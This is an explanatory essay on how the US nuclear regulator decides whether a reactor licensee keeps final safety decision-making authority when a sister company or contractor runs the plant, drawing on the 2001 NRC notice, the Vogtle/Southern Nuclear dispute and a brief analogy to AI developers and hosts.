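# Who keeps control of safety decisions when an affiliate or partner runs a licensed system

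## What does it mean for a licensee to keep control of safety decisions?

A company that holds the licence for a nuclear reactor often has another company run the reactor, either a sister firm under the same parent or an outside contractor. Airlines, radio networks, shipping lines, banks, medical practices and, more recently, makers of AI models split the work in similar ways. Somebody then has to establish whether the first company still controls the decisions that affect safety. The ideas are easiest to explain using nuclear power, where regulators have had to write them down.

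Vogtle, a nuclear plant in eastern Georgia, is an example with sister companies. Georgia Power, an electric utility, owns 45.7% of it and three other bodies own the rest, by the figures in Southern Nuclear's *Alvin W. Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*. Georgia Power was once the licensed operator as well. Then the people who ran the reactors moved into a new company, Southern Nuclear, which has the same parent as Georgia Power and now supplies the managers and runs Vogtle from day to day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had to approve the change. Its staff later used the case as an illustration in the NRC's *Criteria for Triggering a Review under 10 CFR 50.80* (2001), a notice to the industry about when such arrangements need consent. (10 CFR 50.80 is the federal regulation on transferring a reactor licence.)

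A *licensee* is a company that a regulator has authorised to run a system and holds accountable for its safety. An *operating company* runs the system day to day, whether or not it owns the system or appears on the licence. Southern Nuclear is both the licensee for operating Vogtle and its operating company, but at many plants these are two different firms. *Affiliates* are companies under the same parent or common ownership, such as Georgia Power and Southern Nuclear. A *partner* is an outside company that works with the licensee under a contract or in a joint venture.

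A *licence transfer* passes a licence, or control over it, to another company and usually needs the regulator's consent. The NRC's staff handbook, *Procedures for Handling License Transfers* (2017), separates direct transfers from indirect ones. In a direct transfer, a new company takes over the plant or the authority to operate it. In an indirect transfer, the licensee stays the same but somebody new gains control of it, for example by setting up a holding company above it.

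International documents use a confusingly similar term, "operating organization", for the licensee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that most nuclear countries draw on. One of its documents, *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, uses the term for the authorised body, meaning the licensee, and calls a contractor that does the operating an "external support organization".

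### Responsibility, ownership, operation and the power to decide

Legal responsibility is the simplest of the four to locate, because it nearly always stays with the licensee. In its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the IAEA gives the licensee the prime responsibility for safety throughout the life of a facility and states that the licensee cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors have duties of their own, but these do not reduce the licensee's. Under a footnote, a firm that runs a facility without authorisation is also responsible for its safety. The rule protects the public from a licensee that blames its contractor. However, an outsider can learn very little about who makes the safety decisions from knowing which company is responsible, because the licensee would still be responsible if it had stopped making any.

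Ownership means holding the plant itself, or shares in the company that holds it. Daily operation means supplying the people who manage and run it. The power to decide is harder to define. The NRC looks for final decision-making authority, the power to make a decision that nobody else can change, overrule or reverse. A licensee has therefore kept control if it can still make the decisions that affect safety, or reverse them in time. An executive who can only read a contractor's reports and comment on them has no control. One who can order a shutdown has some, but may act too late. If a contractor restarts the reactor on Saturday with a doubtful pump and the executive finds out on Monday, the plant has already run for two days on the contractor's judgement.

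The four can sit with different companies, as these American cases show.

| Plant | Owner | Licensed to operate | Runs it day to day | Final say on safety, as the NRC saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, after the transfer | Georgia Power and three others | Southern Nuclear | Southern Nuclear | Southern Nuclear |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1999 | AmerGen, half of it British-owned | AmerGen | AmerGen | PECO, the American half-owner of AmerGen |
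| Maine Yankee, 1997 | Maine Yankee Atomic Power | Maine Yankee Atomic Power | Managers from Entergy Nuclear, with the plant's own staff | Maine Yankee's board |
| Fort Calhoun, 2012 | Omaha Public Power District | Omaha Public Power District | Exelon, with a mixed staff | Omaha Public Power District |

Three Mile Island shows how equal owners can have unequal power over safety decisions. PECO and British Energy each owned half of AmerGen, the plant's licensee, but US law forbids foreign ownership, control or domination of a reactor licensee. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, the agency made AmerGen adopt a "negation action plan", under which PECO kept control over safety-related decisions and US citizens had to make them.

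The staff at a plant are a poor guide to who controls it. Southern Nuclear needed the NRC's consent to take over Vogtle, even though much the same people kept running the reactors. Maine Yankee did not need consent when an outside firm, Entergy Nuclear, supplied its president and its vice president for licensing. The NRC accepted the company's reasoning because the newcomers became employees of Maine Yankee as well as of Entergy and took direction from Maine Yankee's board, which could dismiss them at any time. The NRC took the same view a year later of the Clinton plant in Illinois, where a PECO manager became chief nuclear officer but reported to the chief executive of the utility, Illinois Power, and every licensed reactor operator remained an employee of Illinois Power alone.

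I̶n̶ both cases the regulator followed the line of command.

That line may not have been firm. A president on loan from Entergy presumably expected to return there, and a board that hires outsiders because it lacks experienced managers may hesitate to overrule them.

The label given to an agreement is also an unreliable guide to who controls safety. Entergy had an agreement at the Cooper plant in Nebraska too, and the NRC (2012), in a note to the press, described Entergy as the company Cooper had "hired to operate that facility". The McCook Gazette's *NPPD, Entergy end service contract for Cooper Nuclear Station* reported that the utility called the same arrangement a support services agreement, under which it kept ownership of the plant and responsibility for running it safely. By the time the two companies ended the agreement, five Entergy employees were working at the plant.

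### Why companies split the roles

The usual argument for a separate operating company is expertise. A utility with one reactor has to keep a full set of specialists for it, while a company that runs a fleet can share them and apply lessons from one plant to the next. Southern Nuclear, for example, has eight units in its fleet, according to its *Vogtle Media Guide*. In the late 1990s, several midwestern utilities with only a few reactors each combined their operating staffs in a joint firm, the Nuclear Management Company, but kept ownership of their plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had already told the NRC, while asking for quicker approvals, that such joint operating companies would probably improve reliability, safety and profits together. Its comment appears in an appendix to *Potential Policy Issues Raised by Non-Owner Operators*, a staff paper by the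 NRC's executive director for operations, Callan (1997).

The evidence for a safety benefit is thin. Callan (1997), in *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure*, sorted the country's reactors into five groups by who owned and ran them. The 15 units run by companies that did not own them had the best long-term trends in measures such as emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, though he called the differences "not dramatic". None of the 15 had been on the NRC's watch list of troubled plants, while the 44 units each owned and run by a single private utility had appeared on it 89 times in total. But those 44 had also appeared on the list of superior performers 46 times, against four for the 15. The operating companies that had taken over licences by then were all affiliates of the owners, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about hiring an outsider.

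A later study of 40 years of reactor data, by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, found a larger effect, on output. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) summarises their results. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency, mostly because plants spent fewer days out of service. The two changes came together, so the figure does not isolate the effect of running reactors as a fleet, but it does show how valuable a good operator is to an owner. It also suggests a possible conflict of interest, since the company deciding whether a fault justifies an outage may be one that earns more by avoiding outages.

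The other motives for using a separate company are liability and finance. In principle, such a company can limit an owner's losses to what the owner has invested, and the Nuclear Management Company was a limited liability company. This protection has limits, since reactor owners must carry insurance against off-site claims and a direct transfer requires a change to the indemnity agreement with the government.

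A plant's owners can affect safety through its budget without giving any orders about safety. Ten New England utilities owned Maine Yankee Atomic Power, which kept no earnings and had a $5 million fund for unexpected work. The utilities had to pay for anything beyond that from their own operating budgets. An NRC assessment in 1996 found that pressure to produce cheap power had limited the money for repairs and upgrades, although Callan saw no clear link between this kind of ownership and poor performance. *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum (SRM) SECY-97-304* (Travers, 1999) records that NRC staff refused an industry commenter's request to leave budgets and staffing levels out of the test for control, because whoever sets them can affect the licensed work.

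### Why regulators care who decides

Before granting a licence, a regulator examines the applicant's organisation, staff qualifications and finances. If another company then makes the decisions, the regulator has examined the wrong company. An application to transfer a licence must therefore contain as much technical and financial information about the proposed new licensee as a first application would. When the owner and the operator are different companies, the NRC examines the finances of both and checks the contract between them to see who will pay the operator's costs.

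The choice of licensee matters more because the NRC leaves so much to the licensee afterwards. When Omaha Public Power District turned to Exelon in 2012, one of its board members had the impression that the plant would not restart without outside management. The NRC replied that it does not suggest whom a licensee should hire or fire, and that licensees decide how to comply with its rules. Because the NRC takes this position, it has few occasions besides licensing to ask whether the people in charge are fit for the role.

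The NRC may not finish reviewing a management agreement until well after it takes effect. Exelon began managing Fort Calhoun in September 2012. The NRC asked to see the full agreement the following January and received it in March. The agency's project manager did not tell the utility that the staff had found no transfer of authority until September 2013 (Wilkins, 2013, *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit No. 1*). By then Exelon had been running the plant for a year, though the reactor had been shut down since 2011.

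### Affiliates and outsiders

A regulator can learn less about who controls safety decisions from a licensee's contract with a sister company than from its contract with an outside contractor. The sister companies' shared parent can appoint their directors, set their budgets, decide their executives' bonuses and settle disputes between them informally, and none of this has to appear in the contract. The contract may also be weak because the licensee would probably need the parent's permission to dismiss its sister company.

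The contract matters more with an outside partner, because most of the partner's authority comes from it. But the payments under it can give the partner a strong interest in keeping a reactor open. Exelon's agreement at Fort Calhoun was to last 20 years and would have brought it $400 million by 2033, according to AP's *Nebraska Nuclear Plant Contract Termination Will Cost $5M*. The utility closed the plant in 2016 and paid $5 million to end the contract, which is some evidence that it had kept control of that decision. A much larger exit fee could have left the utility with little freedom to close the plant, even if it had the same right to do so.

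The line between an affiliate and a partner is not always clear. Subsidiaries of four utility groups owned the Nuclear Management Company in equal shares. Each group therefore owned part of the firm that ran its reactors, but a quarter share alone would not have let any group give the firm orders.

### AI models

AI has a similar arrangement. A *developer* trains a model and decides how it is built to behave, and a *host*, which may be a cloud company, a government agency or an affiliate of the developer, runs the model on its own computers. But most AI developers hold no licence. No regulator has examined them and named them as the companies answerable for their models' safety, and they can usually hand a model to a host without asking a regulator. Whether a developer keeps control therefore depends mostly on what the contract allows and on whether the developer still has the technical access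 to see how the host uses the model, change the model, or switch it off.

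## How does the US nuclear regulator decide whether an operating company has taken control?

Under 10 CFR 50.80, nobody may transfer a reactor licence, or any right under one, unless the Commission, the appointed body that heads the NRC, consents in writing. The full wording, which appears in the NRC's *In the Matter of Holtec Big Rock Point, LLC* (2026), covers any transfer, whether direct or indirect, voluntary or involuntary.

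The rule covers operating companies because it applies to "any right" under a licence. A licence lets a utility possess and operate a plant, and the utility can give up the right to operate it while keeping the right to possess it. It is often hard to tell whether this has happened, because a contract for "services" might mean that a hired firm sends a few advisers, lends the utility top managers or takes over the whole workforce. NRC staff worked on a test from 1997 to 2001, and the result was a five-page notice to the industry, Regulatory Issue Summary 2001-06.

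### Final decision-making authority

The test in the NRC's notice is whether the licensee has given another firm final decision-making authority. A firm that only advises does not have that authority, even if the licensee always follows its advice. Similarly, a senior manager at the licensee who reviews a contractor's decisions afterwards has final authority only if he can overrule or reverse them. The NRC set no time limit for the reversal, so the power to cancel a restart a week later would satisfy the wording, as would the power to prevent it.

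The notice defines a final decision in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a decision is final if the current licensee cannot modify, overrule or reverse it. In a footnote, it is final if nobody except the decision-maker can. The two definitions give the same answer for an independent contractor. They can differ when a third company, such as a shared parent, can overrule the contractor but the licensee cannot. The contractor's decision is final under the main text in that case, but not under the footnote. The main text fits the purpose of the rule better, since the NRC wants to know whether the licensee has lost control.

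If authority has passed to another firm, that firm and the licensee apply for the NRC's consent. NRC staff check that the firm is qualified to hold a licence, and the agency then issues an order and amends the licence to name the firm. According to *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum* (Callan, 1997), the Commission wanted licensees to submit their agreements while they were still proposals, so that staff could do a quick "threshold review" to decide whether a full review was necessary.

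A service agreement also needs approval if it changes a plant's chain of command, even when no authority passes to the other firm. Each plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits, also specify the chain of command and the qualifications for certain posts, so changing the chain of command requires a licence amendment.

### The 22 areas

The notice lists 22 areas in which NRC staff look for a transfer of authority. The NRC did not rank or group them, but they fall into rough groups by subject.

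| Subject | What the list covers |
|---|---|
| Running and stopping the plant | Starting up; running on or shutting down for repairs; closing permanently; the emergency preparedness programme; radiation protection, chemistry and fire protection services |
| Equipment and repairs | Judging whether safety equipment is operable; deferring repairs to it; maintaining it |
| People and money | Staffing levels for licensed personnel; changes to posts that the technical specifications require; terms of employment for licensed staff; budgets and spending |
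| Design and engineering | Control of the plant's design; engineering work on safety systems; records of the design basis; deciding whether a change needs NRC approval; engineering services for compliance and licensing |
| Reporting and checking | Approving event reports; deciding whether to notify the NRC of an event; choosing quality audits, approving the reports and accepting the responses |

Some of these powers determine how others are used. An operability determination is a judgement on whether faulty safety equipment could still do its job. If an engineer finds that an emergency pump could not, the operators usually have a limited time under the technical specifications to repair it before they must shut the reactor down. A contractor that makes the final decision on operability can therefore keep a reactor running, or stop it, even if the contract reserves the shutdown decision for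 the licensee.

Section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations lets a licensee make some changes to its plant without prior approval. Whoever decides that a change qualifies also decides that the NRC will not review it beforehand.

The staffing items cover only the posts that the technical specifications require and licensed personnel, the people whom the NRC has individually licensed to operate the reactor or supervise its operation. A contractor could therefore reorganise the accounts department without raising any question of a transfer. The item on budgets has no such limit. An industry commenter had asked the NRC staff to remove it.

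Two commenters argued that control over wages should not by itself count as control over terms of employment. Travers disagreed, reasoning that the regulations assume licensed operators work for a licensee. A firm that sets the operators' wages would normally be their employer, so it would need to be a licensee too.

The industry also objected to the items on reporting. One commenter argued that event reports only give the NRC information and don't affect how safely the plant runs. Another called them clearly secondary. Travers replied that reporting either is a licensed activity or directly affects one, and left the items in. He gave little explanation, but a good reason to keep them is that a contractor with the final say over reports could hide its own mistakes from the regulator. If it also chose the audits and accepted the responses, it could hide them from the licensee too.

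The list omits site security. The NRC explains that companies that guard plants typically do nothing else there, and that a review might be necessary if such a company also took on work in the listed areas. This describes the market for guards in 2001 and gives no reason to think that a licensee could safely give up the final say over security. One commissioner, Diaz, had twice recommended that the guidance cover security.

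### How many areas make a transfer?

In December 1997 Callan presented the staff's first proposal, under which a firm with final authority in any one of 13 areas would have to become a licensee. In October 1998 the NRC published a version for comment that added a 14th area, the terms of employment for licensed staff. Three utilities and an industry policy group replied. Two of the four argued that authority in a single area should not be enough and that the staff should judge the whole arrangement.

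Travers partly agreed. His draft guide of June 1999 had 13 areas again, because the staff had merged two overlapping items about running with faulty equipment and shutting down for repairs. It sorted most of them into three tiers:

- **Major decisions:** running on or shutting down for repairs, starting up, closing permanently and controlling the design. A firm with final authority over these needed a licence.
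- **Day-to-day running:** operability, deferred repairs and quality assurance. Final authority here also required a licence.
- **Financial control:** staffing levels, organisational changes, terms of employment and budgets. A firm needed a licence only if it had the final say in a majority of these areas.

The draft did not make clear whether a firm had to hold just one of the four major decisions or all of them. None of the tiers included the two items on reporting, although Travers insisted in the same paper that a firm with final authority over them must have a licence.

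The Commission refused to publish this version and told the staff to separate areas that would trigger a review automatically from areas to weigh together. In September, *Draft Regulatory Guide on Criterion for Triggering a Review* (Travers, 1999) listed 16 automatic triggers and six areas to weigh together, which make up the present 22. The six were radiation protection, chemistry, fire protection, engineering on safety systems, design records, and compliance and licensing engineering. The financial items became stricter, since any one of them could now trigger a review on its own. The Commission let the staff publish this draft for comment but did not endorse its content.

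Three organisations commented, and one wanted an exemption for affiliates. *Publication of Final Regulatory Guide on Criterion for Triggering a Review* (Travers, 2000) describes the request. The exemption would have covered a sister company that provided only administrative or technical support, if its employees held posts in the licensee's organisation and reported to licensee managers who kept final decision-making authority. The regulator's staff declined because the criterion already covered the point and they could not see what the extra paragraph would add.

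On paper, the exemption would have changed nothing, since a licensee that met the last condition would have passed the test anyway. In practice, it might have encouraged companies to treat any agreement with a sister firm as harmless and not show it to the NRC. The staff also did not make the test stricter for affiliates, even though their shared parent can settle matters outside the contract.

In October 2000 the Commission voted four to one to reject the final guide. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000), Chairman Meserve opposed it because a regulatory guide normally describes a method that the staff accept as meeting a rule, while this one listed factors and left the staff to decide each case. He doubted that the subject was ready for anything more precise.

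Commissioner Merrifield objected that the draft did not properly define final decision-making authority. He observed, "at the risk of sounding sarcastic", that a licensee could apparently avoid a review by giving somebody that job title. He also found a broader test elsewhere in the draft, which would have required a licence for any firm with authority to control and perform work that substantially affected licensed activities. He thought it inconsistent that maintenance on safety equipment automatically triggered a review but engineering on safety systems did not. Finally, he objected that the staff expected inspectors to notice when a licensee had crossed the threshold, without clear guidance on what it was.

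Commissioner Dicus voted for the guide and thought it was good enough. The NRC had approved more than 70 requests related to licence transfers while the staff worked on the guidance, and fewer than five had raised serious questions about non-owner operators. She thought the staff had handled those cases well and had better uses for their time.

The Commission told its staff to turn the guide into a less formal notice, drop the distinction between automatic and collective triggers, limit the staffing items and discuss site security (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). It also told them to try to define more clearly both final decision-making authority and the competencies a licensee must keep to use it.

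The February 2001 notice contains the definition, and the sentence about managers who review decisions afterwards addresses Merrifield's point about job titles. The notice does not list any competencies that the licensee's staff must have, so a licensee could pass the test if it had a clear right to overrule its contractor but employed nobody who understood the reactor well enough to do so.

The notice is also vaguer than the guide that the Commission had rejected for being unclear. It replaces the threshold with the principle that an operating company is more likely to need a licence the more areas it has final authority over. The NRC's explanation is that some areas matter more than others and that each agreement is likely to be unique. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed number, because companies could write contracts to stay just below it, but a weaker objection to automatic triggers.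 It is hard to think of an agreement that would give a contractor the unreviewable right to start a reactor without the contractor needing a licence.

### Cases with and without consent

The notice includes several arrangements the NRC had already considered. The arrangements at Maine Yankee and Clinton did not need the NRC's consent, because the managers on loan from Entergy and PECO took orders from the licensee's board or senior management. Two other arrangements required consent.

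The River Bend plant in Louisiana belonged to Gulf States Utilities. When Entergy Corporation bought that company, another Entergy subsidiary, Entergy Operations, became the plant's licensed operator. The existing operations staff moved to Entergy Operations without wholesale changes.

By November 2000 the owners of six plants had asked to transfer operating authority to the Nuclear Management Company, the midwestern utilities' joint firm. The owners remained licensed to possess the plants. Although the company's stated purpose was to provide services on the owners' behalf, the NRC reviewed the transfers and added the company to each licence as authorised to use and operate the plant.

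The main difference is that the chain of command at Maine Yankee and Clinton ended inside the licensee, while at River Bend and the Nuclear Management Company's plants the right to operate passed to a separate company with its own management. Consistent with this, Clinton's control room staff remained employees of Illinois Power, and the NRC noted that PECO itself would not be doing anything that required a licence.

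In these cases, staffing and ownership did not determine whether a plant needed consent. Outsiders held the most senior nuclear posts at both of the plants that needed no consent. River Bend needed consent even though its workforce hardly changed, and so did the members of the Nuclear Management Company, even though they still owned their plants.

These cases do little to show exactly when a licensee needs consent, because none of them was in dispute. Maine Yankee and Illinois Power concluded that they didn't need it and the staff agreed, while the other licensees recognised that they did and applied. The notice has no example of the NRC rejecting a licensee's claim to have kept control.

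In 1997 Callan described a harder case, which the notice left out. The US Department of Energy wanted to take over the licence for a spent fuel store at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, and proposed to delegate most of the powers on the staff's list to a contractor. The staff were still considering which of the two was directly responsible for meeting the licence's obligations and should therefore be named on it.

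### An invented agreement

Suppose Northbay Electric, an imaginary utility with one reactor, signs a ten-year agreement with Harrow Nuclear Services, also imaginary. Harrow supplies the plant manager and the heads of engineering and maintenance. All three become employees of Northbay as well as Harrow and report to Northbay's chief nuclear officer. The licensed operators stay on Northbay's payroll. So far this looks like the arrangement at Clinton, but the regulator's decision also depends on the details of the contract.

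| Term of the agreement | Who has the final say |
|---|---|
| Harrow's plant manager decides when to shut down and restart, and Northbay's chief nuclear officer can countermand him at any hour | Northbay |
| Only Northbay's board can close the plant permanently | Northbay |
| Harrow's head of engineering makes operability determinations, which are "binding on both parties" | Harrow |
| Harrow can defer repairs to safety equipment and sends Northbay a list each month | Harrow, because Northbay can only read the list |
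| Northbay's board sets the annual budget, and Harrow can move money within it | Northbay on the total, Harrow on much of the spending |
| Harrow sets the licensed operators' pay | Harrow, which may count as their employer |
| Harrow drafts event reports and Northbay's licensing manager approves or rewrites them | Northbay |
| Harrow runs the chemistry and radiation protection programmes, and Northbay cannot change its procedures | Harrow |

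Harrow has the final say in five of the 22 areas (operability, deferred repairs, terms of employment, chemistry, and radiation protection) and in part of a sixth, spending. Under Callan's 1997 proposal, the operability clause would have been enough to require a licence. Under the September 1999 draft, the clauses on operability, deferred repairs and terms of employment would each have triggered a review, while those on chemistry and radiation protection would only have counted towards a collective judgement.

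The 2001 notice gives no definite answer. Five areas is well short of half, but Harrow's decisions on operability and repairs largely determine whether the reactor can keep running. The NRC would therefore probably want an application, and Northbay would be unwise to sign before asking the NRC.

Northbay's lawyers could delete "binding on both parties" from the agreement and let the chief nuclear officer reverse any operability determination or deferral as soon as it is made. They could also return decisions on pay to Northbay and give it the right to change Harrow's procedures. The agreement would then resemble Clinton's closely enough that Northbay would probably not need consent, even though the same Harrow managers would still be doing the same work.

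The changes would help somewhat, because the chief nuclear officer could now stop a bad decision. But the notice does not require Northbay to show that he hears about such decisions in time to stop them, or that he has ever overruled one.

### How the NRC uses the test now

The notice still appears to be current. The index in the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries*, last updated in December 2025, marks three other notices from 2001 as withdrawn, but not this one. The regulations around it are changing quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 measures that would revise several parts of its rules, including Part 50, which contains section 50.80, Power Magazine reported. New hearing procedures apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, but none of their three tracks covers licence transfers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

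In 2013, the regulator's staff found no transfer of authority at Fort Calhoun, although the agreement gave Exelon a large role. The plant adopted Exelon's management model, which NEI Magazine described as a detailed guide to every aspect of safe operation.

In her letter closing the review, Wilkins extended the criterion from a firm that provides advice, as in the 2001 notice, to one that provides "advice and personnel". This matches what the NRC had already accepted at Maine Yankee and Clinton. The letter gives the conclusion without discussing any of the 22 areas, so another utility could not learn from it how close Fort Calhoun had come to needing consent.

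A recent case concerns a change of owner at Big Rock Point, a small Michigan reactor that closed in 1997. Its operators have since dismantled it, and the licence now covers only a store of spent fuel and some land. The NRC's notice of the application, *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC, Holtec Palisades, LLC, and Holtec Big Rock Point* (2026), names two licensees from the same corporate group. Holtec Palisades was the licensed owner, and Holtec Decommissioning International was the licensed operator.

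In September 2025 the group asked to move ownership of Big Rock Point from Holtec Palisades to a third Holtec company, Holtec Big Rock Point. Holtec Palisades also owns the Palisades reactor. According to the application, the change would support that reactor's return to power operation and bring Big Rock Point into line with Holtec's other decommissioned plants. The operator would stay the same and nothing at the site would physically change.

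The NRC received no hearing requests and consented to the transfer on 11 March 2026, after finding both the new owner and the operator qualified. NRC staff required proof of insurance before the transfer could close. The consent expires after a year unless the companies complete the transfer or get an extension.

The operator was staying, so the application did not depend on the test for operating companies. But it shows that section 50.80 applies in full between sister companies, even when only the ownership of a fuel store changes. The arrangement also divides the roles more clearly than a service agreement would. Both companies are on the licence, so the NRC has examined the operator and can enforce the licence against it directly.

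The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published in May 2026, proposes a separate set of rules, Part 57, for fleets of small reactors. According to the summary in the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a company could obtain licences for many reactors of one design in a single application and use the same operating programmes at all of them. It could also apply to run them from another site or let them run autonomously. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

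The proposal's table of contents in the Federal Register (2026) lists a separate section on licence transfers. However, the NRC's summary has no counterpart to the 22 areas, and remote operation would make some of them harder to apply. For example, a firm in one city might start and stop reactors for a dozen owners elsewhere. An owner might have a contractual right to overrule the firm but no control room of its own and nobody on duty to notice a mistake. Under the wording of the 2001 notice, that owner would keep final authority, although it could seldom use it in time.

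The NRC might also find it harder to notice a transfer of control. In 2000 the staff were relying partly on inspectors to spot licensees that had transferred control without applying for approval. Under Part 57, the NRC would use targeted inspections of these reactors instead of stationing inspectors at them full time.

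## How can an outsider tell which company in a group is in charge?

In September 1992 Georgia Power asked the NRC to make its sister company, Southern Nuclear, the licensed operator of the Vogtle plant. The NRC did not agree until March 1997. In the meantime it had to deal with an allegation by two Georgia Power managers, Marvin Hobby and Allen Mosbaugh, that control had already passed to Southern Nuclear without the NRC's consent. They had first complained in 1990. Their claim was hard to check because the two companies had the same parent and several executives came to hold posts in both.

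### How the group merged its nuclear managers

Southern Company owned five utilities, including Georgia Power and Alabama Power. Those two ran six reactors between them, and the group wanted one company to run all six. *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (Barth, 1995) describes how the group went about this. Barth, the NRC staff's lawyer, wrote the document as a draft decision for the licensing board, the panel of judges hearing the dispute, but the board never adopted it.

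In November 1988 the group moved the nuclear support staff into one office in Birmingham, Alabama, and called it the SONOPCO project. The project was not a company, and its staff all stayed on the payroll of one of the two utilities or of the group's service company. In December 1990 the group incorporated Southern Nuclear and later moved the office staff to it. The last stage, transferring the operating licences, needed the NRC's consent.

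The group had meant to incorporate sooner but was delayed by Oglethorpe Power, which owned about 30% of Georgia Power's nuclear plants and had intervened in the case before the Securities and Exchange Commission. So the managers of six reactors worked for two years in an organisation that was not yet a legal entity.

The dispute centred on two of the group's executives. Joseph Farley, a former president of Alabama Power, led the project and expected to become chief executive of the new company. He was an officer of the parent but not of Georgia Power. Patrick McDonald was executive vice president for nuclear operations at both Georgia Power and Alabama Power. Formally, he reported to Georgia Power's president, William Dahlberg, on everything to do with Vogtle. Hobby and Mosbaugh believed he actually reported to Farley.

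### Four signs of control

Hobby ran a small office in Atlanta that Georgia Power set up in December 1988 to deal with the nuclear managers in Birmingham. A Labor Department decision describes his experience, and Varga (1995) sent that decision to the licensing board in *Supplemental Information Potentially Relevant and Material to Board Proceeding*. McDonald objected to the office and would not cooperate with it. Hobby took the problems to Dahlberg, who did not seem able to fix them, and Hobby concluded that Dahlberg had no real control over McDonald. In April 1989 he wrote a memo warning that Georgia Power would be violating its licence if McDonald was taking direction from anyone but Dahlberg.

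Mosbaugh was a manager at the plant itself. In September 1990 the two men petitioned the NRC. According to the NRC's *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1997), they argued that Farley controlled Vogtle in four ways.

| Sign of control | What Hobby and Mosbaugh alleged | How the NRC staff answered |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | The nuclear executives reported to Farley | Orders ran from Dahlberg through three Georgia Power vice presidents to the plant's general manager |
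| Policy | Farley set the approach to outages and was involved in a case about electricity rates | Georgia Power set nuclear policy, and Farley had only reviewed some draft testimony for the rate case |
| Hiring and firing | Farley employed, supervised and dismissed nuclear staff | The record did not show that he had |
| Costs | Farley and the parent's president approved the nuclear budget | Dahlberg approved it, and Georgia Power's board also approved the capital budget |

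These are sensible things to look at, and the US telecommunications regulator uses a similar list, but the evidence was better for some than for others.

The two men had little direct evidence about daily operations. Hobby agreed under cross-examination that he knew of no occasion when McDonald had taken direction from Farley about running Vogtle. Mosbaugh had never been inside the Birmingham office, and in an earlier case he had described the chain of command the same way the company did. Their lawyer relied heavily on telephone lists that included Farley among the people to call if something went wrong at the plant. McDonald said that a future chief executive needed to be kept up to date, and Farley said that the staff knew he wanted to be told. That explanation is plausible, and receiving such calls does not show that Farley gave orders.

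The dispute over policy mattered for safety because the petitioners complained that managers scheduled outages with no spare time, assuming everything would go right. McDonald testified that he had developed Vogtle's outage philosophy in 1983, while working at an Alabama plant, and had brought it with him. If so, the policy came from elsewhere in the group, but the man who brought it was now a Georgia Power officer.

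The evidence on costs was better documented. Georgia Power's management council reviewed the budgets before Dahlberg approved them. Farley also reviewed them for the parent, whose president issued guidelines on earnings and capital needs. The NRC staff thought this appropriate for a holding company. Barth went further, arguing that NRC rules left the budget process to the licensee, so how Georgia Power drew up its budget could not show a transfer of control. In 2001 the NRC took a broader view and put budgets on its list of 22 areas. An inspector using that list would also want to know whether Dahlberg could have spent more on Vogtle than the parent's guidelines allowed.

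None of the four signs covers influence without orders. McDonald testified that Farley led the whole project, much as a chief executive would, but never encroached on Dahlberg's decisions about a plant. He also denied that Farley had ever influenced him on the operation of Vogtle. He may well have been right, but he and his colleagues could expect to work for Farley before long, and people often try to please a future boss without being asked.

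Even people inside the group were confused about Farley's position. In March 1989, an in-house magazine announced that he had taken overall responsibility for technical services to the group's nuclear plants. Dahlberg later said the announcement went a little too far. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *In the Matter of Georgia Power Company, et al* (1993) records testimony in Hobby's case from Georgia Power's senior executive vice president, who said he thought Farley was an officer of Georgia Power.

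### The finding and the penalties

In March 1997 the NRC staff concluded that no unauthorised transfer had taken place. Georgia Power had given the agency some inaccurate information about its organisation, though:

- At a meeting with the Commission in March 1989, McDonald left out George Hairston, the senior vice president directly below him, when describing the chain of command. Hairston corrected this by letter on 1 May.
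- A chart in the plant's safety report gave Dahlberg the wrong title.
- The company's 1991 reply to the petition misdescribed the membership of its management council and gave Farley a title for 1988 that he did not hold until March 1989.

The staff regarded these errors as minor and did not penalise them. The staff had known about Hairston's position all along because an earlier amendment to the safety report described it. Still, the errors show that Georgia Power's senior executives could describe their own chain of command incorrectly to the regulator.

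The NRC did impose three civil penalties on Georgia Power for other matters that the petition raised. The company paid $100,000 because staff opened a valve that the plant's technical specifications required to stay closed. It paid $200,000 for giving the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information about tests of the emergency diesel generators, after one of them failed during a loss of outside power in March 1990. The third penalty was for discriminating against Hobby and Mosbaugh because they raised concerns.

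### How much weight the finding can bear

Most of the case's record seems to concern what Georgia Power told the NRC about its diesel generators, with comparatively little about who ran the plant. The case produced over 35 depositions, nearly 600 exhibits and more than 12,500 pages of hearing transcript. NRC (1995), a second draft decision by the agency's lawyers, puts the transcript of the diesel generator hearings alone at over 12,000 pages.

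The licensing board had also limited the hearing on control to whether Georgia Power misled the NRC about who was in control. This was a narrower question than the allegation, and a company could pass that test by accurately describing a bad arrangement.

Mosbaugh settled with Georgia Power after the hearings had finished, and in August 1996 the board dismissed the case at their joint request, without making findings. (Hobby was not a party because the board had decided that he lacked standing.) The NRC staff therefore had to decide the petition without a ruling from the board. They had already rejected the claim of an illegal transfer in April 1993, but the Commission set that decision aside because it wanted them to consider the outcome of the hearing first. After reviewing the evidence, they rejected the claim again.

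By then the staff were not neutral, because they had appeared at the hearing as witnesses and argued that Georgia Power was in control. Frank Miraglia, who signed the decision on the petition, had signed the NRC's *Order Approving Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., as Exclusive Operator* (1997) a day earlier. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and the direct evidence for Farley's control was weak, but no independent judge ever tested the finding.

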